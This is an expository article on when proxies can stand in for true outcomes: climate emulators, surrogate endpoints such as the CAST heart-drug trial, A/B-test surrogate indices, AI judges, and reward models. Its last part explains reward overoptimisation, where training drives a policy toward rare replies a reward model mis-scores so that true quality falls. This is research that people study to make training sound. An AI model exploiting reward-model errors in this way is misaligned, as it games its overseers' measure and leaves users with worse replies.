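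The largest test used a two-layer model of the atmosphere and ocean with 256 × 256 grid points in each layer, or roughly 100,000 degrees of freedom. The reduced model kept about 200 waves, around 0.15% of the total. Majda and Qi changed the strength of the background flow by 5% to 10% in some runs and the random forcing in others. The reduced model captured the changes in energy and heat transport at the large scales it kept. This is impressive because a change in the background flow affects every wave, including those the reduced model leaves out.

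These tests used a more detailed simulation as the truth. Because its equations were known, the researchers could perturb it and measure the response directly. Nobody can do this to the real atmosphere, so an evaluator with only observations would have to estimate the response from correlations over time.

### Where linear response breaks down

The fluctuation-dissipation theorem covers only pushes small enough that twice the push gives twice the response. A marble in a bowl shifts a little when someone tilts the bowl a little, and its small movements while the bowl is still indicate how much it will shift, but not how far away the rim is. Majda and Qi call this restriction to small, proportional responses a fundamental limitation. They let damping and noise depend on the total variance so that the model can also handle larger changes.

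The theorem is also hard to apply to small pushes. For a constant push on one variable x, the response of any quantity depends on its correlation with the earlier value of −d(log p)/dx, where p is the equilibrium distribution. For a bell curve with variance 1, this expression is x, so ordinary correlations were enough for the two rooms. In a system with thousands of variables and lopsided distributions, estimating p takes an enormous amount of computation, so researchers often substitute a bell curve. According to Majda and Qi, the theorem can predict changes in the mean very well and changes in the variance with some accuracy. Applying the theorem also requires a long record of the undisturbed system.

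A model can fit its data closely and still be unstable. Majda and Qi cite earlier work on quadratic regression models that matched their data with high precision but whose statistics could diverge to infinity in finite time. Requiring the nonlinear terms to conserve energy prevented this.

### Climate models that agree about the past

Climate scientists have one observed record of warming, and more than one explanation can fit it. Greenhouse gases warm the Earth, while aerosols (fine particles, many of them from burning fuel) cool it on balance. A model with too much aerosol cooling can still reproduce the record if its *climate sensitivity*, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, is also too high.

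Suppose greenhouse gases add 3 watts per square metre and the Earth has warmed by 1 °C. If aerosols take away 1 watt, the remaining 2 watts caused the warming, or 0.5 °C per watt. If aerosols take away 2 watts, the figure is 1 °C per watt. Both models match the past. If the air then becomes clean, the first predicts a total warming of 1.5 °C and the second 3 °C. (This leaves out the heat that the ocean absorbs, which delays the warming.)

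Uncertainty about aerosols leaves a wide range of climate sensitivities consistent with the temperature record. *Estimating trends in the global mean temperature record* (2016) fitted a simple model to that record with aerosol effects at the high and low ends of their plausible range. The estimated sensitivity ranged from 1.2 to 3.7 °C per doubling of CO₂. Errors in the temperature measurements affected the estimate much less.

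In a full climate model, the assumed aerosols have a similar effect. *Climate simulations for 1880-2003 with GISS modelE* describes a standard run that warmed too little. Reducing the sulfate weakened the aerosol effect from −1.37 to −0.91 watts per square metre and raised the simulated warming from 0.53 to 0.75 °C. The researchers regarded the runs as sensitivity studies and did not treat the improved fit as evidence for the new aerosol figures. They wanted acceptable alternatives to come from better observations and aerosol modelling.

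Researchers can also build an ensemble of model versions that differ in sensitivity and simulate the modern climate somewhat differently. *Using the past to constrain the future* (2012) describes weighting each version by how well it agrees with observations. The weighting helps only to the extent that versions with different sensitivities also differ in the observed quantities.

A second kind of measurement can distinguish between explanations that fit the first equally well. *Earth's Energy Imbalance and Implications* (2011) treated both the aerosol effect and the climate's response as unknowns, and chose the combination that best fitted temperature and ocean heat uptake together. That combination had an aerosol effect of −1.6 watts per square metre in 2010, stronger than most earlier climate simulations had used. The paper inferred this value from the climate's behaviour, because nobody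 had measured the aerosol effect directly.

The benchmark *ClimateBench v2.0* (2026) now requires a separate check for compensating errors. Each model must run the historical period with aerosols changing and everything else held at pre-industrial levels. It passes if the planet cools and the aerosol effect in 2015 lies between −2.0 and −0.5 watts per square metre. The check is pass or fail because no observations exist of a world in which only aerosols changed. It excludes the worst cases, but with the 3 watts of greenhouse warming assumed above, the net effect could still be anything from 1 to 2.5 watts. Two models could therefore pass, match the same warming and differ in sensitivity by a factor of 2.5.

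### Learned climate models in a warmer world

Climate models that learn from data have the additional problem that a warmer climate may lie outside their training data. *Deep learning to represent sub-grid processes in climate models* (2018) trained a neural network to represent processes too small for a climate model's grid. The network ran stably with ocean temperatures up to 3 K above those in training, but uniform warming of 4 K produced unrealistic patterns of heating. A network trained only on the warmer climate failed at the poles of the cooler one, where temperatures were below any in its training data. Training on both climates largely solved the problem for conditions in between.

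NeuralGCM combines a conventional solver for large-scale air movements with a neural network for the rest. *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate* (2023) reported that the model's response to a 4 K warming of the oceans was very different from its response to 1 K or 2 K, and probably unrealistic. *Testing NeuralGCM's capability to simulate future heatwaves* (2024) used the model to simulate the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave as if it happened in the middle of this century. The resulting temperatures were plausible, provided that land and air still interact as they do today, which drier soils could change.

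*Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (Chen, Leung and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version with the oceans up to 4 K warmer. Global average temperature and precipitation responded much as they do in physics-based models, as did the main wind patterns of the lower atmosphere. The warming at upper levels and the changes in stratospheric winds differed from those models.

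That is a clear improvement on the 2023 result, though the test is easier than it sounds because Chen and colleagues prescribed the ocean temperatures. Air over the sea stays close to the temperature of the water, so prescribing a warmer ocean produced much of the surface warming. The test also compares NeuralGCM with other models, since there are no observations of a world 4 K warmer.

The Ai2 Climate Emulator, ACE2, simulates the whole atmosphere with a neural network. In *ACE2*, Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues (2024) trained it to predict the next two six-hour steps from the current weather, sea surface temperature and carbon dioxide level. They trained one version on a reconstruction of past weather and another on output from SHiELD, a physics-based model. Both closely followed the temperature trend from 1940 to 2020. For most variables, the error in the SHiELD version's ten-year average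 climate was only 1.1 to 1.5 times the difference between two runs of SHiELD.

The team then kept carbon dioxide at its 1940 level while the oceans warmed as they had in reality. The stratosphere correctly stopped cooling, but much of the warming near the surface also disappeared. With the same ocean temperatures, the surface should still have warmed, especially over land at high latitudes.

*Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) traces the error to the training data. Ocean temperature and carbon dioxide rose together, so the network could fit the record even while attributing part of the ocean's effect to carbon dioxide. As with greenhouse gases and aerosols, a good fit was not enough to separate the two effects.

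When the oceans were 4 K warmer but carbon dioxide stayed at historical levels, the SHiELD version of ACE2 predicted cooling over land. According to earlier work that Clark and colleagues cite, its rainfall response was surprisingly realistic, so checking rainfall alone would not have revealed the error.

Another version, ACE2-SOM, was trained on settled climates at one, two and four times the recent level of carbon dioxide, with a simplified ocean. It correctly predicted the settled climate at three times the recent level and was reasonably accurate for a gradual rise. After a sudden quadrupling, however, the air shifted almost at once towards its final state. The lower atmosphere reached that state in about 90 days, although the ocean should have delayed it for much longer. Rainfall dropped about ten times as much as it should have.

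ACE2-SOM's training data included cold oceans and high carbon dioxide, but never together, so checking each input separately against its training range would not have flagged the combination.

Errors in a model's response to change can also distort its ordinary statistics once it interacts with something that reacts to it. *ACE2-NEMO* (2026) connected ACE2 to a full ocean model. The coupled model ran for 100 years with a realistic average state, but winds and radiative cooling responded differently to sea surface temperature. The researchers suspect that this weakens the feedbacks that make El Niño and La Niña grow and persist. In a historical run, the sea surface also cooled unusually after 1980.

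*Applying the ACE2 Emulator to SST Green's Functions* (2025) reports a more favourable result for changes in the pattern of ocean temperature. ACE2's radiation response was qualitatively similar to the physics-based model's, and ACE2 ran about 100 times as fast. But the paper cites evidence that the version trained on past weather probably underestimates the radiation response to historical warming.

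Clark and colleagues broke the link between the two causes by running nine new SHiELD simulations of five years each, in which the oceans warmed by 1 K a year. Every 30 days they set carbon dioxide to a base level multiplied by a random factor between a quarter and four. The base level was one, two or four times the recent level. They then trained a new version of ACE on a mixture of old and new data totaling 90 simulated years, compared with about 132 and 120 for the two earlier models.

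With 4 K warmer oceans, the new model's temperature response was typically off by only 0.22 K. It also warmed at the right speed after a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. A version with the same design and amount of training data, but without the random carbon dioxide, improved only partly on the older models, so the variety of the data mattered more than the quantity.

The new model still has an unexplained fault. In one of four 1,000-year runs with constant carbon dioxide, moisture in the stratosphere fell to almost nothing in year 506, and the global temperature then rose by 1.6 K in about eight years. Clark and colleagues found no sign that the random data was the main cause.

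Their method also needs a physics-based model to experiment on, because nobody can vary the real Earth's carbon dioxide at random every 30 days. If SHiELD responds incorrectly to warming, a perfect copy will have the same error.

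## How do medicine and online experiments decide that a proxy can replace the outcome?

Medical researchers can assign a treatment at random and measure the response, which climate scientists can't do with the Earth's carbon dioxide. But outcomes such as strokes or deaths can take a long time to appear. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, use the term *surrogate endpoint* for a proxy that replaces a trial's main outcome.

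### Prentice's criterion

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a definition that most later work starts from. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate, T for the true outcome and f for a probability distribution. Then

f(S | Z) = f(S) if and only if f(T | Z) = f(T).

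Checking this directly would take a large number of trials, so Prentice also gave criteria that researchers can examine in a single one. The treatment must affect both S and T, and S must predict T. The criterion that does most of the work is

f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S).

The criterion requires that once someone knows a patient's surrogate, also knowing the treatment does not help predict the outcome. If blood pressure met this criterion for strokes, patients with the same blood pressure would have the same stroke risk whether they took the drug or a placebo.

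A correlation between a surrogate and an outcome shows only that the surrogate predicts the outcome. A treatment may also affect the outcome by a route that bypasses the surrogate, and a correlation among patients who all had the same treatment can't show whether it does.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Heart attack survivors who have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats. Buyse and colleagues report that the US Food and Drug Administration approved both drugs because of their effects on heart rhythm. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which began in 1987, tested whether suppressing the beats prevented deaths.

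The researchers stopped giving both drugs in 1989. Journal Watch (1991) reported that after an average of 10 months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo (3.5%). Irregular heart rhythms, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on the placebo.

*Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* notes that the drugs suppressed the extra beats, which is what the surrogate measured. A follow-up trial of a third drug, ethmozine, ended early in 1992, also because of higher mortality.

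A surrogate's validity depends on the treatment as well as the disease. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* notes that a marker may meet Prentice's criteria for one intervention and fail them for another. A surrogate's failure in one group of patients also doesn't necessarily apply to other patients. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, doctors later applied the trial's result to people with quite different heart conditions, without direct evidence.

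### The surrogate paradox in numbers

Statisticians speak of a *surrogate paradox* when a treatment improves the surrogate, a better surrogate goes with a better outcome, and yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Suppose higher values are better for both, and

outcome = surrogate − 2 × treatment + chance,

where treatment is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others. The treatment also raises the surrogate by 1.

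| | Placebo | Treatment | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average surrogate | 10 | 11 | +1 |
| Average outcome | 10 | 9 | −1 |
| Average outcome of patients whose surrogate is 10 | 10 | 8 | −2 |

Suppose the surrogate has a standard deviation of 3 within each arm, and chance variation in the outcome has a standard deviation of 1. The surrogate and the outcome then have a correlation of 0.95 in each arm, and pooling the arms lowers it only to 0.90. Someone who looked at the correlation and the rise in the surrogate would expect the treatment to help.

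The problem shows in the last row, where Prentice's criterion requires the two averages to be equal. But filling in that row means measuring outcomes in treated patients, which the surrogate was meant to avoid.

Even with those outcomes, the criterion is hard to confirm. Researchers usually test whether the treatment still affects the true outcome after they adjust for the surrogate. Finding no significant effect doesn't prove there is none, and a small trial is more likely than a large one to miss a real effect. The criteria also require a treatment effect on the true outcome, but people mostly want surrogates when they have no convincing evidence of one. *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the main requirement "a very high, and probably unrealistic standard".

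An earlier alternative was to estimate what share of the treatment's effect the surrogate explains. Buyse and colleagues calculated a share of 134% for two large ovarian cancer trials, with a 95% confidence interval from 73% to 195%. The share can exceed 100% because the effect that remains after adjusting for the surrogate may be in the opposite direction.

### Patients and trials

Buyse and colleagues replace the yes-or-no test with two measurements. The first, which they call the individual-level R², is the squared correlation between surrogate and outcome across patients, after removing the average effects of trial and treatment.

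The second is association across trials. In each trial i they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, αᵢ, and its effect on the true outcome, βᵢ. In its simplest form, the trial-level R² is

R²(trial) = cov(α, β)² / [var(α) · var(β)].

The trial-level R² is 1 if a treatment's effect on the surrogate exactly predicts its effect on the outcome, and 0 if the two effects have no linear relationship. The surrogate in the example above has an individual-level R² of 0.9, but its trial-level R² could be close to zero if other treatments had hidden harms that varied in size and were unrelated to their effects on the surrogate.

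They called a surrogate valid only if both values were close to 1, and applied this to two cases.

| Surrogate | True outcome | Individual-level R² | Trial-level R² | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time until ovarian cancer progresses | Survival time | 0.89 | 0.94 | Valid |
| Change in eyesight after 6 months, in macular degeneration | Change after 12 months | 0.48 | 0.69 | Not reliable |

The cancer result is less general than it appears in the table. Buyse and colleagues had only four trials, which was too few, so they treated each hospital in the two larger trials as a separate trial. This gave them 50 units of 2 to 274 patients each. All 50 compared the same two drug combinations, so they provide no direct evidence about a different drug. Buyse and colleagues call it a "leap of faith" to assume that a new treatment will follow the same relationship, and say the assumption rests mainly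 on biology. The surrogate also saves little time here, since most patients die within a year of progression.

Their simulations roughly indicate how many trials the method needs. With 10 patients per trial and treatment effects that varied little, the software failed to fit the full model in 56% of runs with 10 trials, 17% with 20 and 2% with 50. When the effects varied more, 20 trials were almost always enough to fit it. These figures count only how often the software produced an answer, and an accurate answer may take more trials.

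### Predicting long-term effects from short experiments

Internet companies run far more experiments than hospitals do. In an *A/B test*, a company shows a random group of users a changed product and compares them with everyone else. The company might want to know how many users will still be subscribed in a year, but a typical test is much shorter. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a study of industry practice, defines the short-run effect as the effect after 7 days or after the length of a typical experiment. *Proxy metrics* are short-run measurements that may be informative about the long run.

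The simplest approach is to multiply the short-run effect on a metric by a conversion factor. The resulting estimate can be badly wrong if users tire of a novelty or click on headlines that disappoint them.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues proposed the *surrogate index* in 2019 to make use of many short-term measurements together.

1. In historical data, fit a model that predicts the long-term outcome Y from short-term outcomes S and user characteristics X. The prediction, E[Y | S, X], is the index.
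2. Run a short experiment and calculate the index for each user.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treated group's. The difference is the estimated long-term effect.

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the three assumptions behind this. Treatment assignment must be as good as random. The short-term outcomes must together satisfy Prentice's criterion. The relationship between short-term and long-term outcomes must be the same in the historical data as in the experiment.

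Adding more short-term outcomes makes the second assumption more plausible, because the treatment has fewer ways to affect the long-term outcome without changing them. But hidden factors may still influence both the short-term and long-term outcomes. Suppose loyal customers both watch more films and keep their subscriptions longer. A model that uses watching to predict retention will predict higher retention from any change that increases watching, even one that doesn't make customers more loyal. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such estimates exaggerate long-term effects and can miss a fall in retention.

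The index has worked in practice. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared the effect on the index with the effect on revenue observed over 18 months. After the first month of data, the two estimates were statistically indistinguishable. Choosing whom to target by revenue over one to six months, instead of by the index, did not detectably beat the company's existing policy.

A company may also accept some wrong answers if using a proxy lets it run more tests. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) studied this tradeoff at Netflix and concluded that, under fairly reasonable assumptions, the extra tests were worth more than the reliability of measuring long-term effects directly.

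### Choosing a proxy from past experiments

A company with hundreds of old experiments can check directly which proxies moved with the long-term outcome. Tripuraneni, Richardson and colleagues (2023), in *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments*, did this with 307 A/B tests of a recommendation system. They define the quality of a proxy as the correlation between its measured effect in a new experiment and the true long-term effect:

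quality = r / √(1 + noise variance / variance of true proxy effects),

where r is the correlation between the true effects on the proxy and on the long-term outcome.

The best proxy therefore depends on the size of the experiment. Suppose that in a small test, proxy A has an r of 0.8 and a variance ratio of 8, while proxy B has an r of 0.4 and a variance ratio of 0.44. Their qualities are 0.27 and 0.33, so B is better. In a test with 100 times as many users, the noise variance falls by a factor of 100, so the qualities become 0.77 and 0.40, and A is much better.

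The best combination of metrics that Tripuraneni and colleagues found had a quality of 0.30, compared with 0.28 for an earlier method and 0.26 for the best single metric. All three are low. Under their model, if average effects are zero, a quality of 0.30 means that the proxy moves in the same direction as the outcome about 60% of the time. Decisions based only on large, clear movements would be right more often.

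*Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (2026) proposes combining the proxy with the long-term outcome in experiments large enough to measure both. The more closely true effects on the proxy have followed those on the outcome in the past, the more weight the experimenter gives the proxy.

### When noise looks like agreement

Past experiments give only noisy estimates of the true effects on the proxy and the outcome. Noise that is independent between the two estimates hides a real relationship, while shared noise can create a spurious one.

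Shared noise is common because both estimates usually come from the same people. Suppose the treated group happens to get slightly more of the enthusiastic users. They click more this week and stay longer, so both effects look positive even if the change did nothing. Tripuraneni and colleagues found that the noise in many of their proxies correlated at about 0.6 with the noise in the long-term outcome.

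They illustrate the danger with artificial data in which the true effects have a correlation of 0.2, the noise has a correlation of 0.7, and the noise variance is twice the variance of the true effects. The expected correlation between the estimates is

(1 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.7) / (1 + 2) = 0.53.

The observed agreement would still be 0.47 if the true effects were unrelated. Running more experiments of the same size would only measure this false agreement more precisely. Tripuraneni and colleagues instead estimate the noise and its correlation within each experiment, then fit a model that separates the noise from the variation in true effects.

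The hospitals in the ovarian cancer study have the same problem. If a hospital happens to give one treatment to its healthier patients, both progression and death will come later in that group. Since the individual-level R² was 0.89, chance alone could produce a similar R² between the estimated effects. Buyse and colleagues also fitted a model that allows for this, and its trial-level R² was still high, at 0.95. But the standard error rose from 0.017 to 0.098, so the evidence is weaker than it first appeared.

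### Applying these criteria to AI evaluation

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) adapt the surrogate index to judges. They use a small set of trusted labels to learn what label each judge score predicts, then apply this calibration to other systems. For each new system, they collect a few more trusted labels and test whether the average prediction error is zero. If it isn't, they recalibrate or decline to report a score.

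They tried this on 4,961 prompts and five systems, one of them deliberately unhelpful. The calibration passed the test for the ordinary systems. For the unhelpful one, the predictions were too high by 0.31 on average, and the test detected the error. With trusted labels for 5% of the data, the method ordered 99% of pairs correctly. However, the trusted labels came from GPT-5, so the experiment shows that one model's scores can predict another's, but not whether either predicts what happens to users.

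Schultzberg (2026), who works at Spotify, asks in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* when a company can release a change to a product based on a language model without an A/B test. Schultzberg treats each past change, such as a new prompt or a different model, as a trial with one effect on the test score and another on users. The score can replace the A/B test only if the effects on the score predict the effects on users across changes of the same kind.

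Agreement between a judge and people on single replies does not establish that a proxy can replace the outcome. Neither does Prentice's criterion, even if it holds in every experiment. Schultzberg gives an example in which every change raises the score by 1 or 2 and affects users only through what the score measures. A higher score is good for users under half of the changes and bad for them under the other half. The outcome for users rises or falls by 1, and the size of the rise in the score does not predict which.

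Schultzberg derives a rule for when to release a change, drop it or send it to an A/B test, assuming the relationship between the proxy and the outcome is known. In a worked example with a customer-support agent, the trial-level R² is 0.6 and the company accepts at most a 10% risk of releasing a change that doesn't help. It can release changes that raise the proxy score by at least 2.94 points and drop those that lower it by at least 3.02. Only about a fifth of changes meet either threshold, so the company still has to test the rest.

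The R² is hard to estimate from old launches for the reasons above. In the same example, independent noise makes a true R² of 0.6 look like 0.24. Subtracting the noise corrects this only if the errors are independent. The errors can be correlated when a team scores the same user sessions that the A/B test measures. A correlation of 0.3 would raise the corrected estimate to 0.86, and a correlation of 0.5 would raise it to 0.98.

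Pooling different kinds of change can also create a correlation between the score and the user outcome. Suppose prompt edits tend to lower both by 3, while model upgrades tend to raise both by 3. The pooled R² can be 0.81 even if the score doesn't predict the outcome within either group. A company that used the score to choose between prompt edits would then do no better than choosing at random.

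The number of past changes matters too. Schultzberg simulated companies that set the risk limit at 5% and estimated everything from their own records. Among companies with 100 past changes, 20% ended up with a rule that exceeded the limit, compared with 6% of those with 400.

The only real data in the study come from Upworthy, a website that tested alternative headlines on its readers. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and Schultzberg compared the change in rating with the change in clicks for 183 headlines. After correction for noise, the R² was 0.023. Under the rule, a headline would have needed a rise of 134 points on a 100-point scale to skip an A/B test, so every headline had to be tested. This is weak evidence against judges in general, since a headline that withholds the point may attract more clicks.

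A rule that works at first can fail later without anyone noticing, because the company no longer measures user outcomes for the changes it releases directly. Schultzberg simulated a product in which large gains in the score stopped helping users. The share of released changes that didn't help rose to 31%, against a promised limit of 10%. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in 1.7% of runs. When the simulated company also ran A/B tests on a random 40% of the changes it released, it detected the problem in 96% of runs.

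## What must a reward model get right?

In Schultzberg's simulated product, large gains in the score stopped helping users. Reinforcement learning changes a system's replies to achieve such gains, while a judge used only for measurement leaves the replies unchanged. Training against a reward model therefore puts more optimization pressure on the proxy than any use discussed so far.

### Training, use and testing

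To train a reward model, developers collect pairs of replies to the same prompt and record which one people prefer. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out the standard method. The reward model gives each reply a score r, and the scores imply a probability that people prefer the first reply:

P(first preferred) = e^(r₁) / (e^(r₁) + e^(r₂)).

A lead of 1 point means a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 3 points means 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

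Developers then use the scores in two main ways. In *best-of-N selection*, a language model writes N replies and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. The language model doesn't change. In reinforcement learning, the developer samples replies from a language model, called the *policy*, and adjusts it so that high-scoring replies become more likely. *Policy gradient* methods, such as PPO, do this by following the slope of the average score. Researchers use the relative entropy from the turbulence tests, which they call the *KL divergence*, to measure how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

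Researchers usually test a reward model by its accuracy on pairs of replies it didn't see in training, which is the share of pairs where it scores the preferred reply higher. These pairs are fixed, but reinforcement learning keeps changing the replies the reward model has to score.

### One bad score in a thousand

Suppose a policy writes a certain kind of worthless reply once in every 1,000 replies. These replies have a true reward of 0, and the best replies have a true reward of 1. The reward model gives the worthless kind a 2 and scores everything else correctly. Its average error is only 0.002, and it orders 99.8% of random pairs correctly.

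With best-of-16 selection, a worthless reply is among the candidates for 1.6% of prompts, and the reward model picks it every time. With best-of-1,000, this rises to 63% of prompts. Reinforcement learning with no limit on how far the policy can move ends with a policy that writes almost only worthless replies. The average score approaches 2 while the true reward approaches 0.

*Regret* is the gap between the best true reward a policy could have reached and the reward it did reach. Fluri and colleagues proved in 2024 that a low training error does not guarantee low regret. The error is an average over the data, and optimisation can move the policy to replies that were rare there. In the example, an average error below 0.001 would have ruled out the failure. If the worthless replies had been one in a million, the error would have had to be a thousand times lower to rule it out.

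Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that wrong scores for replies the policy rarely writes have a negligible effect on training. This appears to contradict the previous result, but the two are compatible because the guarantee covers a fixed length of training. The share of badly scored replies permitted at the start shrinks exponentially as that length increases.

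### How true reward rises and then falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human comparisons were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They labelled 100,000 pairs of replies with it and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised against the smaller models and checked the results with the gold model.

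The gold score first rose and then fell, even as the small model's score went on rising. They call this *overoptimisation*. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score R:

best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N.

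Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25. The best-of-N curve then peaks at a gold score of 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 replies. Choosing from 22,000 replies, about 150 times as many, raises d to 3 and lowers the gold score to 0.75.

Noise that follows a bell curve can't explain the fall by itself. If the score were the true reward plus independent noise, both following bell curves with equal variance, the true reward would rise half as much as the score, but it would never fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has a different shape or some other kind of error is involved. The worthless replies above are one possibility.

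Larger reward models and more data gave higher gold scores. A penalty on the KL divergence did not measurably improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting policy. The penalty worked like stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this could depend on their settings.

Overoptimization also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preferences, and found that the formula describing overoptimization in reinforcement learning also fitted the results for these methods. Correcting for the length of replies did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

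### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of more preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives one from a simple model in which each reply's true reward is drawn independently from a bell curve.

M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, and the policy has no information about any others. On average, it can't do better than the best of those replies, which is at most about √(2·log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. This ceiling is 3.9 for 1,000 comparisons and 4.9 for 100,000, so a hundred times as much data raises it by only about a quarter. Limiting the KL divergence to K sets a second ceiling of √(2K) standard deviations.

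The two ceilings suggest letting K grow in line with log M. A smaller K wastes some of the data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. The KL divergence of best-of-N is about log N − 1, so ten times as many comparisons justify choosing from about ten times as many replies.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted growth with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score each reward model reached closely followed √(log M), with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99 when the labels had no noise. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact curve is less certain than the slow growth.

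The researchers found each peak by looking at the gold scores, which a developer doesn't have. They also approximated reinforcement learning by reweighting a fixed set of replies instead of training a policy.

### Similar accuracy, different policies

If optimisation exploits errors that rarely appear in a test set, accuracy on that test set should be a poor guide to the final policy. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested this with ten reward models, each trained with a different share of its labels reversed. Each model served as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared accuracy with the share of the attainable improvement that the policy achieved.

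The correlation between reward model accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.64 for PPO. Wen and colleagues call this relationship weak, although accuracy accounts for 57% and 41% of the variation. The more practical problem is that reward models with similar accuracy led to policies of quite different quality. All ten reward models shared a base model and differed only in their labels, so a comparison of unrelated reward models might show a weaker correlation.

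Accuracy best predicted the outcome of best-of-N when the test pairs set a middling reply against a poor one, and the outcome of PPO when they set a very good reply against a middling one. PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model has to distinguish between better replies than in best-of-N. Testing with more replies per prompt also improved the prediction, even when the total cost of labelling stayed the same.

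### A perfect ranking that teaches slowly

A perfectly accurate reward model can still train a policy badly. Suppose a policy can give three outputs, each with probability one third.

| Output | True reward | Scores from model A | Scores from model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.51 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.8 |

Model A orders all three pairs correctly. Model B swaps the top two, so its accuracy is 67%. If the policy has one adjustable parameter per output and uses a softmax, which turns these parameters into probabilities, a policy gradient raises the average true reward at the rate

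Σ πᵢ² · (true rewardᵢ − average true reward) · (scoreᵢ − average score),

where πᵢ is the probability of output i. For A this is 0.01/9, and for B it is 0.52/9, so B is 52 times as fast at first. Training on the true reward itself would give 0.56/9, which is only slightly faster than B. In the long run, however, B leads the policy to output 2, with a true reward of 0.8, while A slowly leads it to output 3.

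In best-of-N selection, A has no such disadvantage. It picks the best available output every time, because only the order of the scores matters.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this, based on the *reward variance*, which is the variance of the scores over the replies that the policy is likely to write. As this variance falls, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time grows tenfold, however accurate the reward model is.

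Developers often rescale scores, which removes B's advantage in the example. Dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation makes A about 2% faster than B at first, and A still ends at the better output. A single rescaling for all prompts may not remove that advantage. If A's scores range from −1 to 2 over all prompts but only from 0.50 to 0.52 on this one, they stay close together here after rescaling.

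Razin and colleagues therefore put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. They used an existing reward model as the true reward and trained five others on its labels, each with a different mixture of replies from the policy and other models. They made a sixth by squeezing the true rewards together without changing their order. The table shows the true reward, the sixth model and three of the five trained models.

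| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's replies | Accuracy on other models' replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's replies | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on other models' replies | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. For roughly the first two passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward directly. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under imperfect models, and it could fall.

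After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's replies. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a few models, one of which the researchers designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation is weak evidence about reward models in general.

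### Errors that help

Model B's mistake lowered the policy's true reward by 0.2 in the long run. Shang and colleagues show that a wrong score can also lead to a better result than the true reward would in the same training time.

Suppose the policy starts with a 50% chance of producing the output worth 0.8, a 1% chance of the output worth 1, and a 49% chance of the worthless one. The average true reward is then 0.41. A policy gradient on the true reward changes each output's parameter by the output's probability times the difference between its reward and this average, which is 0.5 × 0.39 for the mediocre output and 0.01 × 0.59 for the best one. The increase is 33 times as large for the mediocre output, so the policy moves toward that output and can stay there for a very long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre output a 0, only the best output's parameter increases.

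Shang and colleagues conclude that in tasks such as mathematics, partial credit can slow training if the policy is much more likely to write partly correct answers than fully correct ones.

They also adapted the accuracy test to weight each error by how much it would harm a particular policy. The adapted measures usually correlated better with training results than ordinary accuracy did, across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, but the correlation could still be weak.

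### A benchmark that predicts one use better than the other

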